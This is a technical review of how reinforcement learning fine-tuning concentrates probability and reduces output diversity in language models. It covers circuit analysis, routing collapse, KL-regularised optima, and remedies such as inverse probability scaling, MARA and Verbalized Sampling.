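A few changed weights can redirect a calculation, because a change in one block alters what all the later blocks receive. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked for such effects with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection matters to a model's answer. Their version has four steps:

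1. Treat each attention block and each MLP as a node. Every block adds its output to the hidden representation and every later block reads the total, so draw an edge from each block to all the later ones. A 32-layer model has 64 blocks and roughly 2,000 edges.
2. Have the model answer a question, then compute a loss, which here is the average of −log p over the tokens the model has just written.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the point where each block reads the hidden representation. The gradient gives the loss's response to a small change in each number.
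4. For each edge, multiply the sender's output by the receiver's gradient, number by number. Add up the products and reverse the sign.

The result estimates how much the loss would rise if the receiver no longer got the sender's output:

change in loss ≈ −(gradient at the receiver) · (output of the sender)

For example, if the sender's output is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), the products are 0.2 and −0.3, which sum to −0.1, so removing the edge should raise the loss by about 0.1. Removing each edge and measuring the loss would be exact, but it requires a separate run of the model for each edge. The approximation estimates the effects of all the edges with one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that the loss changes linearly as the sender's output shrinks to zero, which may be inaccurate for large outputs.

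Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Three pairs show the effect of online reinforcement learning (PPO or GRPO), in which a model trains on answers it has recently generated, and the fourth shows the effect of DPO. The questions came from the mathematics collections MATH, College Math and GSM8K. The team varied how much of each answer they analysed, from 3 to 50 per cent of the average answer length.

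They call the average size of the edge estimates "activation intensity", although it measures effects on the loss, not activity itself. They also computed kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and very high when a few estimates are much larger than the rest.

| Models | Questions | Share of average answer length | Intensity, before and after | Kurtosis, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PPO | MATH | 50% | 0.000358, 0.000405 | 285, 220 |
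| Mistral, PPO | MATH | 3% | 0.00000095, 0.0000036 | 422, 528 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | College Math | 50% | 0.000371, 0.000353 | 915, 748 |

In most settings, online reinforcement learning raised intensity and lowered kurtosis, so importance was less concentrated in a few extreme edges. Mistral followed this pattern when the analysis covered a longer stretch of each answer, but its kurtosis rose when the analysis covered only the first 3 per cent. Such exceptions became rarer as more of each answer was included. DPO also lowered kurtosis but had no consistent effect on intensity.

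This is the main evidence against internal narrowing. If reinforcement learning simply pruned a model's routes, one would expect the opposite change. The result also conflicts with Yavuz's tentative finding that more confident answers depended on fewer interchangeable neurons.

One of the study's measures of diversity, "information complexity," is misleading. It sorts the edges into bins by size and computes the entropy of the histogram. If all edges mattered equally, importance would be spread as widely as possible, but every edge would fall into the same bin and the entropy would be zero. A rise in this number therefore doesn't mean that importance is spread across more edges. The team also computed entropy across each block's outgoing edges, which measures that spread more directly, and this rose in most settings.

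The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. The team used only questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly, with answers of similar length. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes every problem that the model could no longer solve after training, where harmful narrowing would be easiest to find. The analysis also shows only how the model produced one correct answer, not how many other ways it could have reached it.

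The edges are coarse, too, because they join whole blocks. An attention block contains many heads, and an MLP contains thousands of neurons. If training left only a few of them useful, the edges between blocks could stay as strong as before. Two alternative circuits like those Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 could also look identical at the block level.

The starting models had also undergone SFT or similar training. That training may have made their edges more concentrated, so reinforcement learning could have partly restored an earlier pattern. Only a comparison with the original base models would show whether the final models use their connections more broadly than before post-training.

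Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to sampling. SFT and DPO train on fixed examples, while online reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own varied attempts, which they think activates underused connections. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures. At 0.6, intensity rose further in the middle of training and accuracy reached 51.2 per cent. At 1.0, the internal changes were smaller and accuracy levelled off at about 36.5 per cent. They treat this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement. But temperature also affects the quality of the training answers, so it could change accuracy and the connections separately. The more random samples also produced smaller internal changes, so variety in the samples can't be the only factor.

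### Favoured experts

Narrowing could be more literal in a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's layers have several separate MLPs, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only some of them for each token.

If nothing prevents it, the router tends to keep choosing the same experts, which is called routing collapse. Suppose the router selects one expert slightly more often at the start by chance. That expert receives more tokens, so it gets more training and becomes more useful, and the router selects it even more often. The other experts get little training and cannot catch up. Shazeer and colleagues described this feedback loop in 2017 and countered it by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss.

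A common form of the penalty, for N experts, is

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts in equal use, the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert gets every token with a probability of 1, the penalty is 4. Another method adjusts the scores directly, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. Both methods balance the workload, but neither guarantees variety, because experts could receive equal shares of the tokens and still learn nearly the same thing.

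Some evidence suggests that experts remain active during reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues tracked the experts' weight matrices in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over 10 consecutive updates. About 98 per cent of the matrices changed at every update, and only 0.5 per cent never changed. This rules out a severe collapse in which most experts stop training.

Counting changed matrices doesn't rule out a milder narrowing, in which some experts receive very few tokens. A matrix counted as changed if even one of its weights did, so a rarely used expert could look as active as a busy one. Adam also carries over part of its previous movement, so a weight can keep changing for a while after its gradient drops to zero. A better test would count the tokens each expert receives on the same texts before and after training.

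### Competing representations in modular addition

Internal competition can also occur without a router. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues studied networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Networks can solve this by arranging the numbers around a circle and adding their angles.

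There are several suitable circles. If there are p numbers in total, a circle with frequency k places the number t at

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

With seven numbers and k = 1, the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. With k = 2, it is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Angles add up correctly on both circles. When p is an odd prime, there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

A network starts with random numbers, which contain faint traces of every frequency. Ding and colleagues tracked these traces through training and found that a few grew into clear circles while the others shrank towards zero. A frequency was more likely to survive if it had a strong initial trace or a large initial gradient, but neither property predicted the outcome with certainty. Linear differential equations, in which the growth of each frequency depends on the strength of the others, described how the circles grew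 and shrank well. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other grow, and others suppressed each other.

These experiments show how a network can end up with only a few of the possible solutions even though the task favours none of them. However, the frequencies that disappeared were accidental patterns in random numbers and had never worked as methods of addition, whereas a base language model may already have several working methods when RLVR begins.

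More circles also survived when Ding and colleagues had the networks use more numbers to represent each input. If language models behave similarly, larger ones might keep more of their alternatives, and experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters would overstate how much the largest models narrow internally.

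## Why training on rewards concentrates probability

In the networks that learned modular addition, small early advantages helped decide which circles survived. A language model's answers can compete in a similar way, because training on rewards repeatedly samples answers from the model and makes the rewarded ones more probable. Researchers disagree about whether the outputs narrow because of the sampling, the objective with its KL penalty, the algorithm that optimizes it, or the human preferences behind the reward. Each explanation implies a remedy that should restore variety without making the answers worse if the explanation is right, though a remedy can also work for other reasons.

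### How a likelier answer extends its lead

Probability can concentrate on one answer even when several answers earn the same reward. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training samples answers from the current policy, so a likelier answer comes up more often.
2. When a correct answer comes up, the update usually raises its probability.
3. Of two equally good answers, the likelier one therefore gets more of these increases.
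4. Its lead grows, and it comes up even more often in the next round.

Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.6 to a correct answer A, 0.3 to another correct answer B, and 0.1 to a wrong answer C. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.9. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.1 and C has an advantage of −0.9.

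In a softmax policy, every answer has a score called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to a logit is

probability × advantage

This gives 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. The logits of both correct answers rise and C's falls, but A's rises twice as fast as B's. One step of size 1 raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 2 to about 2.06.

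The process slows down as the policy improves. When errors are rare, the average reward is close to 1 and the advantage of a correct answer is close to 0. Following the exact gradient from the starting point above gives these values:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 30 |

Each row takes roughly ten times as many steps to reach as the one before, so most of the narrowing comes late, when little accuracy is left to gain. The run by Yue and colleagues broadly followed this order, with Pass@1 rising mainly in the first 150 steps and Pass@256 falling mainly afterwards. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the updates when errors are rare. In this example, that would speed up the process without changing the ratio at any given error rate.

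Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) build a general theory on this gradient in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that log(p_A/p_B) changes at the rate p_A·a_A − p_B·a_B, where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage. They conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably concentrates probability on a few outcomes, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

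That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Every mixture of A and B that excludes C earns the maximum reward, so the objective doesn't favour a narrow policy over a varied one. The narrowing comes from the way gradient ascent moves softmax logits. Under another update rule, the natural policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to its advantage alone, so A and B would rise equally and their ratio would stay at 2. The theorem implies that the ratio between equally good answers drifts, but the paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which would mean no drift.

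The example also gives every answer its own logit. In a language model, answers share tokens and parameters, so an update that favours A may raise B too. But real training estimates gradients from small samples instead of computing them exactly. If B has a probability of 0.01 and the algorithm draws a group of eight answers per problem, B is missing from 92 per cent of the groups. Those groups don't directly raise B's probability, and may lower it as they raise A's.

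### Dividing the reward by frequency

If frequency causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to cancel it. The method that Sinha and colleagues propose, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by its current probability. A rare correct answer then earns more each time it comes up, which makes up for coming up less often. The gradient on each logit becomes

reward − probability × (sum of the rewards of all possible answers)

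In the example this is −0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for C, so B's probability rises until each correct answer has a probability of 0.5. When rewards differ, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards.

The algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the sampled group and sets a lower limit on the estimate so that rare answers don't earn enormous rewards. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model using HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers that a program can list. The scores are the percentage of all valid answers that the trained model found. FlowRL is another method that tries to sample answers in proportion to their reward.

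| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean formulas that fit the data | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains in coverage, averaged over five random seeds. The result on causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, but even the worst combination scored 17.6 per cent, slightly above GRPO. The comparison doesn't show whether the model also gave more invalid answers.

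A drug-design test does measure quality, because it counts only distinct molecules whose reward exceeds a threshold. On the SYNTH task, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules above the stricter threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, the standard method. On ALL-AMIDE, it found 1,478 above the looser threshold, compared with 1 for REINVENT.

REINVENT did far better in an earlier study, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which took its reward functions from the same source. There it found 1,614 and 5,433 molecules in the two cases. It needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100, so a smaller budget of evaluations can't explain why it found only one ALL-AMIDE molecule this time. Some of the advantage of inverse probability scaling here may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

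The mechanism is clearest in a small grid experiment where two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would reach the first five times as often as the second. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up reaching the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both about equally often, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

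For written reasoning, the effect of the scaling depends on what counts as an outcome. All correct solutions to a typical mathematics problem end in the same number, so if the outcome is the final answer, the scaling treats every solution method alike and does not protect the rarer ones. If the outcome is the full text, nearly every sample is unique, so nearly all the estimated frequencies are equal. The scaling therefore works best where a program can identify which answers are equivalent.

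Another difficulty is that when rewards take many intermediate values, a policy that assigns probability in proportion to reward can put most of it on mediocre answers. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9 per cent of the probability.

### Entropy and the score

The same gradient also determines when entropy falls. In Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, the change in entropy over one small step is approximately

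−(step size) × covariance of log p and p × advantage

where p is an answer's probability. Entropy falls when likely answers tend to have high advantages. In the example with A, B and C, the covariance is about 0.024, so a step of size 1 lowers entropy by about 0.024 nats. If only C were correct, the covariance would have the opposite sign and entropy would rise by about the same amount. Rewarding a good answer that the model rarely gives therefore makes the policy broader, at least at first.

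When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance was high early on and stayed positive, which explains why entropy kept falling. It was also higher on easier problems, where the model's likely answers are usually right.

They developed this analysis to explain an earlier set of runs, in which they had trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. Over 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in score came in the first 200. The relation between the two fitted a simple curve:

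R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy per token in nats, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The effective number of options per token is exp(H), and the score rises linearly as this number falls. It can't fall below 1, so the curve implies a maximum score of b − a. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the curve gives a score of about 0.44 at 0.5 nats and a maximum of 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

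A good fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes the higher score. In these runs, entropy fell as the score rose and both levelled off, so a two-parameter curve could fit the data fairly easily. Cui and colleagues warn that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

Jin and colleagues later got higher accuracy on AIME 2024 when they kept entropy from collapsing, which confirms that the ceiling isn't fixed. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports that exploratory reasoning tends to occur where entropy is high, which suggests that some uncertain tokens are worth preserving.

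Cui and colleagues' proposed remedies lead to the same conclusion. Clip-Cov blocks the gradient on a few tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, KL-Cov raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score across the test benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, and its AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 36.8. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose by only about 2 points.

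This remedy preserved entropy and improved the answers, which is good evidence that the updates it restrains were limiting the models' performance. But these scores measure accuracy, not whether the models kept more methods of solving a problem.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, so that it no longer ranks every mixture of correct answers equally. For a reference model π₀ and penalty strength β, the best possible policy is

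π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which can then be written as

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means moving the policy towards one distribution, π*.

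Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

In this example, the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the reference, and β is 0.05. If A and B both have a reward of 1, their ratio in the optimum is still 2 to 1, while C almost disappears. If A has a reward of 1.0 and B has 0.9, the ratio becomes 2 × e², or about 14.8 to 1, and A has about 94 per cent of the probability.

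GX-Chen and colleagues argue from this formula that, under common settings, the objective itself specifies a narrow policy. They identify two main problems. The first is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. The second is that when rewards are equal, no value of β makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. More computing power or better optimisation wouldn't help with either problem, because training would only get closer to the same narrow target.

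One objection is that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, because the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* to explain how a KL penalty prevents collapse in a model that learns to write deceptive reasoning errors.

Both arguments are mathematically sound because they use different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution varied only if all its high-reward answers have high probability, whereas Juneja and colleagues require only that no answer have zero probability. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets the second standard but would never appear in a sample in practice.

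When rewards are equal, though, the optimum keeps correct answers in exactly the same proportions as the reference, so "collapse" is a misleading word for what the formula describes. If one method was a thousand times as common as another before training, it still is afterwards. The optimum explains why RLVR wouldn't broaden a model's range of correct answers, but not why the number of approaches among correct solutions fell in Lee and colleagues' GRPO runs. RLHF is different because reward models give graded scores that are rarely equal.

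### Tests of a broader target

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers are equally likely in the optimum. It picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely, then gives every good answer y the reward

R(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

In the example with β = 0.05, A keeps its reward of 1 and B's reward becomes about 1.035, just enough to make up for B starting at half of A's probability.

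One test of MARA used a deliberately simple task, in which Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for answering either 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often and earned similar rewards.

The ordinary runs narrowed more than the theory predicts, however. Their optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the target alone can't explain why one answer vanished. Self-reinforcement can. In the exact-gradient example, once C has almost disappeared, the penalty pulls log(p_A/p_B) back towards its reference value at a rate of

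2β × p_A × p_B × (distance from the reference value)

With β = 0.001 and A at 99 per cent, the penalty's correction is only about 0.00008 per unit step, over a distance of 3.9. The reward can push A far ahead while there are still errors to remove, and training may end long before the penalty restores the balance.

A test on open-ended chat gave more mixed results. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and scored its answers to new prompts with a separate reward model. The table shows their figures for the base model, GRPO and the better of two MARA versions.

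| Measure | Base model | GRPO | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on new prompts | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| Variety of wording | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.568 |
| Variety of meaning (embeddings) | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.62 |

Quality didn't suffer, and MARA gave more distinct kinds of answer than the base model, though that difference is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.25. Diversity of meaning stayed as low as under GRPO. In the molecule tests, MARA found only slightly more high-reward molecules than REINVENT (6,834 against 6,569 on SYNTH at the looser threshold), and its molecules were no more varied in their broad structure. Changing the target evidently helps, but much less on realistic tasks than on the choice between 1 and 2.

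### The route to the optimum

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the same formula but attribute the loss of variety to the use of reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), to approach the optimum. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. They consider this a good target because it is always correct and keeps all the variety among correct answers.

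Reverse KL penalises a policy lightly for omitting a correct answer but heavily for giving a wrong one, and forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), does the opposite. With the wrong answer, C, filtered out, the target in the example is two-thirds A and one-third B. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.41 nats but an infinite forward KL, because it never gives B. A policy that keeps A and B at 2 to 1 but gives C 1 per cent of the time has an infinite reverse KL and a forward KL of 0.01 nats. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attribute narrowing in RLVR to reverse KL.

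GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this contrast applies to policies too simple to match the target. A policy flexible enough to match it would do so under either divergence if trained to the optimum. Neither argument settles what happens in practice, because real training runs stop before the optimum and nobody knows how closely a language model can match such a target.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested their explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their method, α-DPG, has a setting α that moves training from forward KL, near 0, to reverse KL, near 1. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others:

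- GRPO without a KL penalty was much more accurate in a single attempt than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. On one problem, GRPO's 16 sampled proofs were identical.
- With α = 0.25, the model solved the most problems within 256 attempts and was more accurate in a single attempt than the starting model, but less accurate than GRPO.
- With α = 0.999, it was about as accurate as GRPO and generally kept slightly more coverage.

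The choice of divergence thus affects variety, but most of the gain in coverage comes with lower single-attempt accuracy.

GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved coverage. At the optimum, β should not affect the proportions of equally rewarded proofs, so this result suggests that the path of training matters. However, the test problems were new to the model, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

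Software may also not optimise the objective that researchers write down. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still give a biased gradient. The simplest estimate, log(π/π₀), gives the right gradient when the software subtracts it from the reward. If the software instead adds it to the training loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. The different estimate that GRPO adds to the loss also has a biased gradient.

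GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's version of the KL penalty may amount to a forward KL penalty, which would change the formula for the optimum. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.05, the ratio of A to B would be about 7.9 to 1 instead of 14.8 to 1, but with equal rewards it would still be 2 to 1. When Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, unbiased gradients gave higher accuracy than biased ones on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They didn't measure variety, so it isn't known how much narrowing the biased gradients cause.

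### Raters who prefer typical text

The reward itself may favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare answers for RLHF prefer familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" plays a central role in mode collapse. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings from which they took 6,874 pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*. Analytics Vidhya reports that annotators favoured the more typical answer 17 to 19 per cent more often, even when the two were equally correct, and gives the model's formula as

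reward = true quality + α · log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the KL optimum raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If A and B are equally good and start at 2 to 1, then with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 the power is 3 and the ratio becomes 8 to 1. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of one-third would sharpen the ratio in the same way. Unlike the equal-reward optimum, this does predict real narrowing, because a modest preference for typical text multiplies the lead that common answers already have.

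More data wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce it, since the raters do have this preference. The same paper finds that SFT has no inherent tendency to narrow outputs and can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its examples. On that evidence, imitation narrows a model when the examples are narrow.

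Typicality bias can't be the general cause of narrowing, because RLVR also narrows outputs and its rewards come from an automatic check rather than human ratings. Even in RLHF, it probably isn't the whole cause. When Kirk and colleagues used a reward model only to choose the best of 16 summaries, variety across different posts didn't fall, though this result is weaker evidence about variety among summaries of a single post.

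As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, which does not change the reward. The prompt is also a weak test of the cause, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as asking for many answers.

Removing the bias from the reward would be a more direct test, and MARA comes close to that. It ignores differences in reward among answers above a threshold and adds a bonus for those with low probability under the reference model. In the chat experiment, this raised the number of distinct kinds of answer, but the answers varied no more in meaning than under GRPO. This is some evidence against typicality bias as the main cause, but it comes from only one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and bias in the reward model could still have determined which answers passed the threshold.

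## Whether a narrowed model can be widened again

Causes such as typicality bias explain why a model's probability concentrates on a few answers, but not whether it will stay concentrated. Researchers can test for locking by trying to widen the model's range of answers. They can raise the temperature, change the prompt, alter the model's internal activations during generation, or train it further.

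| Attempt | Evidence against locking | Evidence for locking |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | More varied answers that are still good | The same answers, or varied nonsense |
| Different prompt | Good answers that the usual prompt almost never produces | The same few answers to every wording |
| Change to internal activations | Varied, sensible text from unchanged weights | No more variety, or damaged text |
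| Further training on varied examples | Variety returns about as fast as a fresh model would learn it | Variety returns much more slowly than in a fresh model, or not at all |

Failure to widen a model in the lower rows of the table is stronger evidence of lasting narrowing, because a model that stays narrow after thorough training on varied examples has few ways left to recover.

### Higher temperature

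Raising the temperature usually recovers little variety. It improved Pass@k only slightly for the RLVR model that Yue and colleagues tested. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that instruction-tuned models' answers to open-ended requests stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures.

One likely reason is that raising the temperature flattens the probability distribution for every token, not just the few that decide what a story is about. If a high temperature gives each token a 1 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, a 300-token answer has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one, so the text can become incoherent before its ideas become more varied.

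### A different prompt

Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, works much better. Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three of their examples from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

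In creative writing, the method raised diversity of meaning to 1.6 to 2.1 times its level with the ordinary prompt. The larger commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions, so the gain is not limited to small open models. The method also gave a better balance of diversity and quality at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4.

The most useful test for locking measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's poems as it went through post-training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With the ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent through all the later stages, so more than half of the diversity the model seemed to have lost by the end of DPO was still available from the same weights.

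Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a typical distribution, which contains many jokes. For example, models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When asked for a distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave one close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence of 0.12).

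In Verbalized Sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, and the averages were 1.83 for the ordinary prompt, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a plain request for many answers reached 92.8 per cent coverage on simple questions within 100 answers from GPT-4o, compared with 77.6 per cent for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

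Answers in a list are also not independent, because the model can condition on the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. These results show that the model can still produce the other answers, but not that the distribution behind the ordinary prompt became wider. They therefore rule out only mode-locking that persists when the prompt changes.

However, some prompt changes don't make a model's answers more varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* made the Olmo 3 Think models answer without written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. On almost every task, their final answers became no more varied, and accuracy fell by 18 per cent on GSM8K and 32 per cent on HumanEval. The paper concludes that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment removed the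 reasoning but didn't test prompts that ask for different answers.

Other parts of the format may matter more. Yun and colleagues found that the special tokens in chat templates, which mark who is speaking, significantly restrict what a model writes. Supplying the start of an answer can also help, as it did for Zhou and Li's Countdown model.

### Models that read their own output

Prompts may help less once a model's own text fills the context. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no topic, task or outside information. They ran three 1,000-round conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the further tests lasted 200 rounds.

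The researchers embedded each stretch of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from the first. The distance grew quickly and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, even though new words kept appearing. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length scored 0.140 higher than the models' conversations.

A conversation can stay at the same distance from its starting point and still express many different meanings, so a plateau in that distance doesn't necessarily mean the conversation has narrowed. A better sign of narrowing is a fall in the Vendi score, the effective number of different meanings, here divided by the number of passages. The models' conversations narrowed slightly on this measure, with the score falling by 0.020 between the early and late rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038).

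Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention:

- They changed the temperature, answer length, decoding method, memory and prompts, and one prompt explicitly asked for diversity.
- They mixed different models, varied the number of copies, used other software for running the conversations and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds.
- They used versions with fewer safety restrictions, altered one model's activations to make it less eager to agree, and trained another with rewards for diversity.

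None of these reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but its output's distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02, perhaps because different stretches of random text have similar embeddings. Rewarding diversity during training made separate conversations significantly more different from one another, but only because the model repeated different nonsense in each.

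These failures don't rule out that some method could work. The study could have missed a modest improvement because most conditions had only three conversations per model and the statistical test was strict, to correct for many comparisons. Kong and colleagues also tested only one or a few versions of each method.

Feedback through the context probably caused the convergence. A model's output becomes part of its input, which makes similar output more likely. Continued training can't be the cause, because the weights stayed fixed throughout every conversation. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, attention heads that find and repeat earlier sequences became somewhat stronger over the rounds. In 61 per cent of 759 such events, the model's top prediction was the token that would continue the earlier sequence. A single model given its own output also reached a plateau, so conversation between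 copies was not necessary.

Earlier training may still have made the models prone to this feedback. The versions with fewer safety restrictions were also fine-tuned, so we can't tell from them how a base model would behave. Whatever the cause, the pattern persists through the conversation's context. The weights are the same at round 1,000 as at round 1, so clearing the context restores everything the model could do at the start.

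### Damping persistent directions

Similar feedback can lock a model into repetition within one long text. *LoopGuard* (2026) reports that diversity stays high at first, drops sharply when the model begins to repeat itself, and then stays low. The drop comes later in larger models.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii interrupt the process through the value cache. For every token it has read or written, a transformer stores keys, which help attention decide where to look, and values, which hold the information that attention retrieves. Their method leaves the keys alone and edits the values in three steps:

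1. Track how the values vary from one token to the next.
2. Find the directions along which they hardly change, meaning that their correlation from one token to the next is above 0.8.
3. Shrink the values along those directions, by about 70 per cent for the newest token and by less for older ones.

If a value has a component of 10 along such a direction, the edit reduces that component to about 3 for the newest token and about 7.4 for a token 200 places earlier. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction, so the model should keep most of the information in its context.

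In the main tests, the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 continued a text about the philosopher Heidegger. Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted a continuation as collapsed if its correlation dimension was 8 or lower. Correlation dimension estimates how many independent ways the model's predictions vary as it writes.

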